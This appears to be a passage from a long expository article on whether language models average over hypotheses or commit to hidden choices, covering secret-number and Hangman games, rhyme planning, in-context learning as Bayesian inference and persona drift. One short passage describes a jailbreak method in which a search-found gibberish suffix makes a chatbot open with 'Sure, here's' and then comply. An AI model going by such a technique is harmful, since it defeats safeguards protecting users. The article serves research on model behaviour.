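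Lowering the temperature to 0.1 made GPT-4o say "yes" to 7 in 89.5 percent of trials and "no" to nearly everything else. These answers are close to those of a host who has secretly chosen a number, though the host would have to choose 7 almost every time.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 games without a contradiction. The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, but when they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 79 percent of games. Most of the contradictions must therefore have another cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

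### The Hangman theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a chatbot needs private memory to host a class of games such as Hangman, in which a host picks a secret word and a player guesses its letters. The theorem covers hosts whose replies depend only on the public conversation and fresh random draws.

Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The host must say yes if the word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the public conversation is the same either way, so a host without private memory has the same probability of saying yes, and no single probability is right for both words. The host can avoid the problem by revealing the word, but then it is no longer secret.

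The proof assumes that the secret can differ between games with identical transcripts. A host that always picks "cat" would answer every guess correctly without private memory, and the player would still have other words to consider. So the theorem rules out a freely chosen secret, consistent with the argument about the cache, but not a secret the host always picks out of habit.

Baldelli and colleagues tested real models by having a program play four turns of Hangman with each model as host, then forking the conversation. In one branch, the program asked the host to reveal its word. In each of five others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the conversation, and one was the revealed word. The host passed if it confirmed only that word. The researchers ran 50 games per condition at a temperature of 0.3 and discarded the models' reasoning after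 each turn. GPT-OSS 20B passed 2 percent of games, Qwen3 32B passed 4 percent, and the larger GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 235B each passed 12 percent.

An ideal averaging host would also do badly on this test. If it considered only the five candidates and gave them equal weight, it would confirm the revealed word with probability 0.2 and deny each of the others with probability 0.8, so it would pass about 8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). A host that gave one word 90 percent of the weight and split the rest equally among the other four would pass about 73 percent of the time without storing anything. A low score therefore shows that a host hasn't settled on a word, but a high score could mean only that it favours one word.

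The failures varied by model. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another branch, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. Four commercial and academic memory systems didn't help, scoring between 0 and 14 percent on Hangman, because they store and retrieve the contents of the public conversation, which don't include the secret word.

### A consistent host without a secret

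Kocakir and Ugurdag use the number game Bulls-and-Cows to show that a chatbot without private memory can avoid ever contradicting itself, although the theorem might suggest otherwise. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero, which leaves 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possibilities. After each guess, the host gives the number of correct digits in the right place, marked with a plus, and the number in the wrong place, marked with a minus. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

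Each answer eliminates many numbers. In simulated games with an honest host, the median number of remaining possibilities fell from 27,216 to 3,864 after the first guess, 542 after the second, about 54 after the third, 5 after the fourth and 1 after the fifth. A host without a secret has to find an answer that fits all the earlier ones, and by the middle of the game few answers do. A host that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 12 percent of games after two turns, 79 percent after five and all of them by the seventh. Even a host that took the earlier answers into account on 95 percent of turns contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

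At each turn, the ideal host without a secret picks at random one of the numbers that fit all its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then forgets it. It never contradicts itself. In 300 simulated games, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average, and both the average and the spread were the same as against an honest host. This illustrates the equivalence between averaging and sampling. Forking the game would distinguish the two hosts, because the host without a secret could name different numbers in different branches.

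A third host cheats by always giving the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. Its answers are also perfectly consistent, so a player can't prove that it is cheating by checking them for contradictions. But the player needs 8.37 guesses on average, or 41 percent more.

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice. At the start of each game, ChatGPT said it had picked a number. A program then chose each guess at random from the numbers that fitted all of ChatGPT's answers so far, so every guess could have been correct. ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games.

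| Game | Numbers still possible after each answer | Number ChatGPT gave at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864; 186; 3; 0 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of its 8 answers |
| 2 | 3,864; 186; 18; 2; 0 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020; 1,082; 220; 30; 0 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 6,864; 810; 167; 20; 2; 1; 0 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272; 159; 20; 5; 2; 0 | None; it said it had forgotten |

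Until the first contradiction, the number of possibilities fell about as fast as it does with an honest host. In the fourth game, ChatGPT's first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT scored it +2. In the fifth game, ChatGPT gave the same answer five times in a row, which suggests it was repeating itself rather than scoring the guesses.

The theorem does not predict these contradictions, since it also applies to the ideal host, which never contradicts itself. They happened because ChatGPT didn't keep track of what its earlier answers implied. By comparing the five games with their simulations, Kocakir and Ugurdag estimate that ChatGPT kept track on roughly 30 percent of turns, and probably no more than 60 percent, though so few games allow only a rough estimate. A host with a real secret could also contradict itself by scoring guesses wrongly,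 but if ChatGPT had chosen 12450 at the start of the first game, it would have had to score all eight guesses wrongly.

A more capable model could behave much more like the ideal host and still have no secret number. To ensure there is one, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that the server draw the number, keep it outside the conversation and score the guesses with ordinary code. Before the first guess, the server would also publish a cryptographic hash of the number combined with some random data, so that the player could check at the end that the number hadn't changed.

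### When the choice is written down

Models can keep a choice once it is part of the text they read. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The researcher gave each model ten numbered options and instructed it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The test program wrote that reply itself, so every run reached the same state. When the researcher then asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten.

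In another version, hidden instructions told the model that its secret choice was option 8, and it then gave that option about 99.9 percent of its answer probability. When asked for the value listed beside the option instead of the option's number, both models were right in all 160 cases. In a third version, the program drew a choice from the model's own probabilities and added it to the conversation history. The model's later answers followed that choice in about 99 percent of branches, so a single random draw was enough to create a lasting commitment once it was in the text.

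These results also suggest that "belief drift" may occur because each turn, including the question about the secret, adds text that can change the model's answer. Luo and colleagues had asked models about a secret concept at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as changes in an internal belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice had been established and almost none when one had. In Shkolnikov's game, two scripted questions and answers narrowed the ten options to one, so a predictor that had never held a belief about a secret option should still have changed its answer.

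A hidden choice recorded in a chatbot's written reasoning lasts only if the system keeps that reasoning for later turns. In a brief trial in November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues read the summary of Gemini 3's reasoning as it hosted a game of Hangman. It picked "GALAXY" in the first turn, but in the next turn it answered that the word had no A and justified the answer using "JUNGLE".

Companies differ in whether they keep a model's reasoning between turns. According to the documentation that Kocakir and Ugurdag reviewed in November 2026, OpenAI describes conversations where the system discards reasoning after each turn, but it also lets developers carry it forward. Anthropic's interface removed earlier reasoning for older Claude models and keeps it by default for newer ones. The documentation doesn't cover whether consumer voice products keep reasoning between turns.

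Baldelli and colleagues measured how much private text helps. They repeated the fork test with hosts that kept all their reasoning, and with hosts that rewrote a short private note every turn. They added a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. The table shows the percentage of games in which the host confirmed only the secret it had revealed.

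| Model | Hangman: no private text | Hangman: reasoning kept | Hangman: private note | Illness: no private text | Illness: reasoning kept | Illness: private note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Private text raised success at Hangman from almost no games to most games. The gains were less reliable in the illness game, where Qwen3 32B often revealed the secret in the public conversation. The private note usually used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what keeping all the reasoning would require.

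A model hosting a guessing game that writes "Secret word: planet" in a private note has picked one word and kept it. This is consistent with the averaging view, because the draw happened when the program sampled the tokens of "planet", and from then on almost all the weight is on that word.

Written reasoning can also make a model seem to have made a choice earlier than it did. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of four numbers and then follow a series of instructions to move and remove them. Whatever the starting numbers, the last one left should equal a number the player set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26 percent of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials. But the researchers had scripted the model's earlier replies, so it could invent four numbers at the final question and work through all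 the steps then.

### Words planned before a line is written

Looking inside the network can reveal unwritten choices that game answers can't. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They looked for features, patterns of internal activity linked to particular concepts. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when done at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they studied.

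Such a plan exists before the model states it and affects later words, so it is a kind of internal commitment. It is compatible with the limits on secret choices because the text before the line break determines the plan, so every continuation sampled from that point starts with the same one. The plan also contained two candidate words, so the network hadn't yet settled on one.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. A model's internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning). Reading a future word from the network's activity isn't enough, since one could also predict the next numbers from a model that only counts in twos, even if it doesn't plan them.

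A simple case is the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model activates features for "accountant" and then writes "an". Switching those features off made the model less likely to use "an" correctly, and strengthening them corrected many errors. The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a".

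Averaging can explain this even if the network hasn't chosen a noun in advance. Suppose the network gives "accountant" a weight of 0.8 and "bookkeeper" 0.2. It should then write "an" with probability 0.8. The next word will be "accountant" if the program draws "an" and "bookkeeper" if it draws "a", so the draw of the article settles the noun. To get the article right, the network has to take upcoming words into account, but it can do this for several possible words at once.

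Couplets require planning over a longer stretch. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete couplets from 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 percent of the time. The features active at the end of the first line mostly represented sounds, such as the vowel and final consonant of "stayed", which many words share. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so although the models planned a sound in advance, there was little sign that they chose the earlier words to lead to it.

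Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason for this. If a model fails to predict "an" during pre-training, the training text supplies it anyway, so the model can still predict "accountant" correctly. A model that learns from its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning may help it more.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that relying only on classifiers can be misleading. In larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, simple classifiers could predict the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. The researchers then replaced parts of that activity to see whether the rhyme changed. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The other models kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line as they wrote the second, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on their rhymes.

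Jacopin found even less sign of such a plan in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the line break usually made the new line start with that word (in 703 of 720 samples in one set of tests) but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Replacing the network's entire activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the earlier result applies, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. However, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It looked for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and for words in the second line that made the rhyme easier to reach. Whether researchers find planning in small models therefore seems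 to depend partly on their method.

Models also represent words they haven't written when the task isn't poetry. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers measured how activity in the middle of a network affects the words the model is likely to produce now or later. For each point in a text, this gives a short list of words that the activity makes more likely. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" while the model wrote only numbers. Suppressing such representations left its writing fluent but made complex internal reasoning harder. In a guessing game, such a list might show whether a chatbot that says "I've picked a number" favours one number or several. But the list would be the same in every run with the same transcript.

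## What in-context learning experiments show

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. The hypotheses in this section are tasks rather than speakers. In-context learning allows a more exact test of averaging than guessing games do, because researchers who build the training data themselves know which tasks it contains and how common each one is. They can then calculate what an ideal averaging model would predict and compare a trained network's predictions with that.

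### One concept behind a prompt

If a prompt says "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained this with a simple model of how training documents arise:

1. A random draw from a prior picks a hidden concept for the document, such as "short biography".
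2. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model. This is a process with an unseen state that changes at random from token to token and determines which tokens are likely. In a biography, the state might move from name to nationality to occupation.
3. The process runs and writes the document.

A prompt strings together several examples that share one concept. A network that has learned the training distribution perfectly will then predict

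P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is the averaging formula, with concepts as the hypotheses. Xie and colleagues prove that if the shared concept is distinct enough from its rivals, it ends up with all the weight as examples accumulate. If each example is four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples favour the right one by about a million to one. The network is still averaging when it does what they call "selecting" the concept, but one weight dominates the average.

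Prompts don't look like training documents, which makes the proof difficult. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples can count as evidence against the right concept. The theorem requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the joins obscure. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) extends this kind of theory to instructions that never occur in training, such as misspelled ones. Its bound on the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples and grows exponentially with how unfamiliar the instruction is, so enough examples can make up for an unfamiliar instruction.

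Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset called GINC. After training on it, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in context, and they did better with more and longer examples. This learning depended crucially on the concept structure of the data. Other findings went beyond the theory. Larger networks learned better in context even when their pre-training loss was the same, and changing the order of the examples changed the results. The theory describes a perfect predictor, so it can't explain why two imperfect networks with equal loss should differ.

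### Averaging over rules in regression

Averaging is easier to see when the output is a number, because the average of two predictions can be a number that neither hypothesis would give. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained networks as follows:

1. Pick a rule, which is a list of eight numbers, from a fixed set of training rules.
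2. Draw an input of eight random numbers, multiply each by the matching number in the rule, add up the results, and add some noise to get the output.
3. Repeat this for up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, all from the same rule.
4. Have the network predict each output from the earlier pairs and the new input, and adjust it to reduce the squared error.

An example where the input is one number instead of eight shows what the ideal network should do. Suppose two rules, y = 2x and y = x, are equally common, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The first pair is x = 1, y = 1.6. This y is closer to the first rule's prediction, so Bayes' rule gives that rule a weight of 0.60 and the other 0.40. The next input is 3, so the first rule predicts 6 and the second predicts 3.

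| Method | Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the rules | 4.8 | 2.41 |
| The likelier rule | 6 | 3.86 |
| One rule drawn by weight | 6 or 3 | 4.57 |

The average, 4.8, has the lowest expected squared error, even though neither rule predicts it. Sampling one rule instead adds 2.16 to that error, which is the variance between the two rules' predictions. If the second pair is then x = 2, y = 3.5, the weight of y = 2x rises to 0.988 and the averaged prediction for an input of 3 becomes 5.96, close to the 6 that the correct rule gives.

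With M training rules, written w₁ to w_M, the ideal network uses the combined rule

ŵ = Σ ωᵢ wᵢ, where ωᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise, and the sum inside the exponential runs over the pairs seen so far. If the rules could instead be any list of numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the best method would be ridge regression, which fits a rule to the pairs while pulling its numbers toward zero. In the small case, ridge regression gives a slope of 1.6 / 1.25 = 1.28 after the first pair and so predicts 3.84, while averaging the two rules gives 4.8. A researcher can therefore tell from a network's outputs which set of hypotheses it is averaging over.

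With up to about 64 training rules, the networks of Raventós and colleagues closely matched the weighted average of those rules. They did very well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. As the number of rules grew, the networks moved toward ridge regression and became able to learn rules they had never seen, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Training on more data made networks below the threshold more like the average over the training rules, but made those above it more like ridge regression, even though averaging would have given a lower training loss.

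Raventós and colleagues call the second kind of behaviour non-Bayesian because the networks no longer treat the training rules as the only possibilities. But ridge regression also averages over hypotheses, using a prior that covers every possible rule. The outputs on both sides of the threshold therefore suggest that the networks average over rules rather than draw one and follow it. The set of hypotheses changes at the threshold, which fits the doubts raised under the third view about a fixed list. However, squared error directly rewards averaging, and these networks, unlike chatbots, output a number without sampling tokens.

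### Retrieving a task or learning one

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, proposed a prior that lies between a fixed list of rules and every possible rule. In their model, rules come in groups, each clustered around a typical rule. New examples change how much weight each group has and shift the centre of each group toward the rule that generated the examples.

Suppose there are two equally common groups of slopes, one centered on 1 and the other on −1. The slopes within each group have a variance of 0.04, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The true slope is 0.5, which is unusual for either group, and for simplicity every example is x = 1, y = 0.5.

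| Examples | Weight of the group around 1 | Centre of that group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5 | Above 0.9999 | 0.78 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.62 |
| 100 | Almost 1 | 0.53 |

Identifying the group takes one example, but learning the unusual slope takes dozens. Lin and Lee call the fast effect task retrieval and the slow one task learning. The same averaging calculation produces both, so a model that seems to switch from selecting a known task to learning a new one may have only one mechanism.

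This explains why a few examples can make a model worse before more examples make it better. The first examples may lead the model to the wrong group, and it needs more examples to recover. Earlier researchers had found that models classify text well even when the examples in the prompt have random labels, presumably because the examples still identify the task. If so, Lin and Lee predicted, a long enough prompt would eventually hurt accuracy, because the model would start to learn the wrong labels. They observed this in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

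*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tests whether large models only select tasks they already know. The researchers gave Llama 2 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but replaced the answers with other strings so that the task almost certainly never occurred in training. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, still scored above 80 percent on average once it had enough examples. When the researchers scrambled the reviews instead of the answers, the model did no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier learned a little from the same scrambled examples and scored about 50 percent, compared with 41 percent for guessing.

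Li and colleagues conclude that the model combines tasks it already knows, here by judging sentiment and then translating that judgment into the new strings. This rules out selecting from a list of whole tasks, but not averaging over combinations of tasks. The evidence that the model can't learn a task from scratch is weaker, because the classifier itself did only slightly better than guessing.

### Do a model's predictions drift?

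Researchers can also test large models whose training data they don't control. If a model averages over possible coins, the martingale property derived earlier implies that its average prediction shouldn't change just because it generates more flips. In the example of personas A and B, the first answer is "yes" with probability 0.66, and the second has the same probability of being "yes" when averaged over both possible first answers.

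In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models 50 results from a simulated biased coin, had them generate more, and checked whether their predictions drifted. Most models passed when they generated 25 further flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers from a bell curve instead of flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and illnesses in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They call the drift "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its prediction without receiving any new information.

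That conclusion is too broad. Under Bayes' rule, the weight of each hypothesis must stay the same on average, whatever the hypotheses are. The average *prediction* must stay the same only if every hypothesis treats each position in the list alike, as a coin does. A model might also consider the hypothesis that a person is inventing the flips and gradually drifting toward heads. Its predictions would then drift even if it averaged perfectly. The failures show that the models don't treat the list purely as coin flips. They are equally strong evidence against the idea that a model draws one coin and sticks to it, since its average predictions wouldn't drift in that case either.

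Falck and colleagues also point out that a small chance of departing from the pattern at each step adds up over a long list. With a 1 percent chance per step, 22 percent of 25-step lists would contain a departure, compared with 63 percent of 100-step lists. They therefore focused on short lists, and the failures there are stronger evidence than failures on long ones.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary task, having Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single text. In their main example, Llama's probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt removed much of the drift, as did fine-tuning the models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

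They interpret the early drift as a warm-up before the model reaches its real belief, but their accuracy figures make that doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama chose the right answer 78 percent of the time when it answered once, but the probabilities it settled on after repeated answering were right only 50 percent of the time. A stable prediction can therefore differ from the answer the model would give to a direct question. With five answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78 percent.

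In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that real models can't be averaging exactly over possible coin biases, because the order of the examples affects their predictions. To find out how much prediction error this causes, they gave the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 lists of 256 binary symbols and compared the models' next-symbol probabilities with those of an ideal averaging predictor. The extra loss was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. For scale, predicting a fair coin flip gives a loss of one bit. With four possible symbols, the extra losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

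After 256 examples, almost any sensible method will predict well, even one that uses only the frequency of each symbol so far, so short lists give a better test. After three heads in a row, the frequency of heads is 100 percent, but the ideal predictor in this comparison assigns heads a probability of 87.5 percent because it still gives weight to coins less biased towards heads. Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the ideal predictor's than to the frequencies, and that the difference was greatest for short lists. This favours averaging as an approximate description of the outputs, with errors that are usually small.

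*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains why designing a network to ignore the order of its examples isn't enough to remove the remaining errors. For instance, a predictor might assign "yes" a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.9 after seeing any answer. It ignores order, but its average prediction still changes after one step.

The approximation also gets worse on realistic data. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) studied predictions from medical records. Language models predicted outcomes for made-up patients, with and without real cases in the prompt. The researchers inferred linear rules from these predictions and compared the change in the rules with the change Bayes' rule requires. The models approximated Bayes' rule only inconsistently. Models already have a lot of background knowledge about these tasks, so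 failing to combine it with new data matters more than a small error on coin flips.

### Several tasks from one prompt

A prompt can also contain examples of more than one task. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed sums with answers written in digits, English, French and Spanish, using 20 examples of each, and then asked for 91 + 83. In one prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B also divided their probability among tasks, but the split differed between models, and some tasks got almost none.

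If the model had selected one task for the whole prompt before answering, it should have given nearly all the probability to one answer, so the result counts against early selection. Shanahan and colleagues' picture of superposition also predicts this result, and Xiong and colleagues present the result as support for that picture. But a single hypothesis, that the writer picks a language at random for each sum, could produce the same probabilities. The same difficulty arose with Persona C, who says "yes" 66 percent of the time.

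Xiong and colleagues then trained a small network from scratch on single-task prompts only. Each task was to copy the character at a particular position in a string. When the researchers mixed examples of two tasks, the network divided its probability roughly in proportion to the number of examples of each. This is strong evidence that a network can combine tasks without being trained on mixed prompts, but simple averaging predicts a far more uneven split. Suppose a prompt has 12 examples of one task and 8 of another, and each task allows a 1 percent chance of an answer that fits the other. Bayes' rule then favours the first task by 99⁴ to 1, or about 96 million to one. A network that gives the two answers 60 and 40 percent is weighting the tasks by their number of examples rather than weighing single-task hypotheses. Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer can carry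 out several tasks together, using a construction that weights each task by the share of examples that fit it.

The mixture is also visible inside the network. Researchers can extract a pattern of activity, called a task vector, that represents the task a prompt calls for. In Llama-3 8B, the vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that reflected the mix of examples. Inserting a blend of two task vectors made the model assign probability to both answers but also produced more irrelevant answers than a real mixed prompt did, so blending explains only part of the effect.

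After the first token of an answer, the model usually continues with one task. Xiong and colleagues call this "generation collapse" and treat it as a limitation, since an ordinary sampling loop can't write out all the answers together. But a model that averages over tasks should behave this way. If the program samples "cent", the model should continue with the rest of the French number, because "cent" is strong evidence for French.

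### Reading beliefs from a network's activity

These tests infer a model's beliefs from its predictions, but two different beliefs can lead to the same prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple example, a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. Suppose a reader joins at an unknown point. If the reader sees "01", the next digit must be the random one. If the reader sees "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probability of a 0 is one half in both cases. But if a 0 comes next, the digit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To predict well over several steps, a network has to distinguish these cases even though its next-token prediction is the same in both.

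Shai and colleagues call the reader's probabilities for the hidden states a belief state. They trained small transformers on the output of known hidden Markov models, calculated the ideal belief state at every point, and found a linear formula that could recover it from the network's activity. In the first process, the ideal beliefs form a fractal pattern, and the same pattern appeared in the network. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

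In the second process, two random digits come before a third that depends on both, and many different beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. This favours averaging as an account of what these networks compute, since they represented probabilities for all the hidden states instead of settling on one. The formula shows that the information is present but doesn't by itself prove that the network uses it.

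Two 2026 studies extended the result to more realistic settings. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the output of 40 hidden Markov models into the prompts of six open language models. The language models had to infer both the process and its current state from the prompt. The researchers could still recover the belief states, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the process and the model.

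*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used ordinary-looking prose whose content depended on a hidden variable with eight states. A network trained on this text tracked the ideal beliefs, but with more noise. A comparison network without that training could also guess the current state better than chance, because the features that marked the states occur in normal writing. Some of what looks like belief tracking in natural text may therefore be simple recognition of the current topic or style.

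The linear picture also has limits. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that when models inferred the mean and spread of a set of numbers, their internal states for different beliefs lay on curved surfaces. Moving these states in a straight line to change one part of a belief tended to disturb other parts, while following the curve had fewer side effects. A blend of two internal states therefore doesn't necessarily represent a weighted average of the two beliefs.

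### From tasks to personas

The clearest evidence for averaging comes from small networks trained on a single kind of data, and it is hard to say what the corresponding result would be for a commercial chatbot. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them, so one can't check which side of their threshold a language model is on. Outsiders can also measure more in some models than in others. Falck and colleagues could use GPT-4 in only some of their experiments because of limited access and resources. The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's strongest chatbots and have had much less post-training.

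Training may matter more than model size. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, and they suggest that instruction tuning may explain this. Their result fits the earlier point that pre-training rewards a model for matching frequencies but post-training may not. A larger model could be better at inferring a task and still give less faithful probabilities.

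Inferring a persona also differs from inferring a task. In most of these experiments, the examples are independent and researchers specified the possible tasks in advance. A speaker's remarks depend on one another, and there is no agreed list of personas, so researchers can't calculate an ideal prediction to compare with the model's. They often have to rely on indirect measures instead, such as the probability a model assigns to each new passage.

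The difference has practical consequences for social scientists who use language models to simulate survey respondents. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) warns that transformers can learn to predict as Bayes' rule requires, but whether they do depends on their training. It cites the drift that Falck and colleagues measured. If a model invents a thousand voters one after another in the same text, their average opinion may change as the list grows, even though the list adds no new data about real voters.

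## How a persona settles or drifts during a conversation

A list of simulated voters can drift because each invented voter becomes part of the text that the model reads next, and the speaker in a conversation can change in the same way. The model treats its own words as evidence about who is speaking, so a chance choice in the first few words can determine which persona speaks for the rest of the conversation. Persona B comes to dominate 30 percent of long conversations overall, but 79 percent of those that happen to open with "no" and under 5 percent of those that open with "yes".

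### How an early word takes hold

Some attacks on chatbots exploit this loop. An attacker uses a computer search to find a string of near-gibberish that makes the model open its reply with words such as "Sure, here's". The string only has to affect these first few words because, according to *The persona selection model*, the model then infers from them that the Assistant is complying with the request and writes the rest to match.

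The temperature setting changes how strongly a model's output feeds back into its later predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities of the base version of Llama-3.1-70B as it continued passages of web text. As the text grew, the entropy stayed about level at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. A low temperature leaves out most of the surprising tokens, so the model reads text that is more predictable than its probabilities implied, and its next predictions narrow further.

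*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper, measured how a model adjusts when its prompt describes the wrong speaker. G. first had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct describe what it thinks about when it looks at the stars, once each as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then ran the model on each answer under two prompts, the original role prompt and a generic helpful-assistant prompt, and recorded its surprise (log loss) at each token. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times higher under the assistant prompt. The gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens.

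G. infers that the model starts with most of its weight on the Assistant and shifts it to the pirate or the detective as evidence accumulates, but calls this speculative. The curves fit that account, though they may exaggerate how long the shift takes, because each point averages over all tokens so far. If the wrong prompt added 30 units of surprise, all within the first ten tokens, the running average would still be 1.5 units too high at token 20 and about 0.4 too high at token 80. A network that picked up the pirate's vocabulary without representing any speaker would also produce a falling curve. Both curves start at 15 to 22 units for the first token, even under the prompt that produced the text. A surprise of 15 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 3 million, so these high starting values probably reflect how the experiment formatted the text.

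Another result in the same paper is harder to fit into a simple Bayesian account. The model wrote short news summaries under 22 personas, and G. then had it play various personas and judge whether it had written them. Bayes' rule would suggest comparing the judging persona with the one that wrote the text, but for distinctive judges such as the pirate and the dragon, comparing the judging persona with the Assistant predicted the verdicts better. G.'s suggested explanation, which nobody has tested, is that a role prompt moves the network away from its default state and leaves the Assistant as the only alternative it can easily evaluate.

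### Self-delusion

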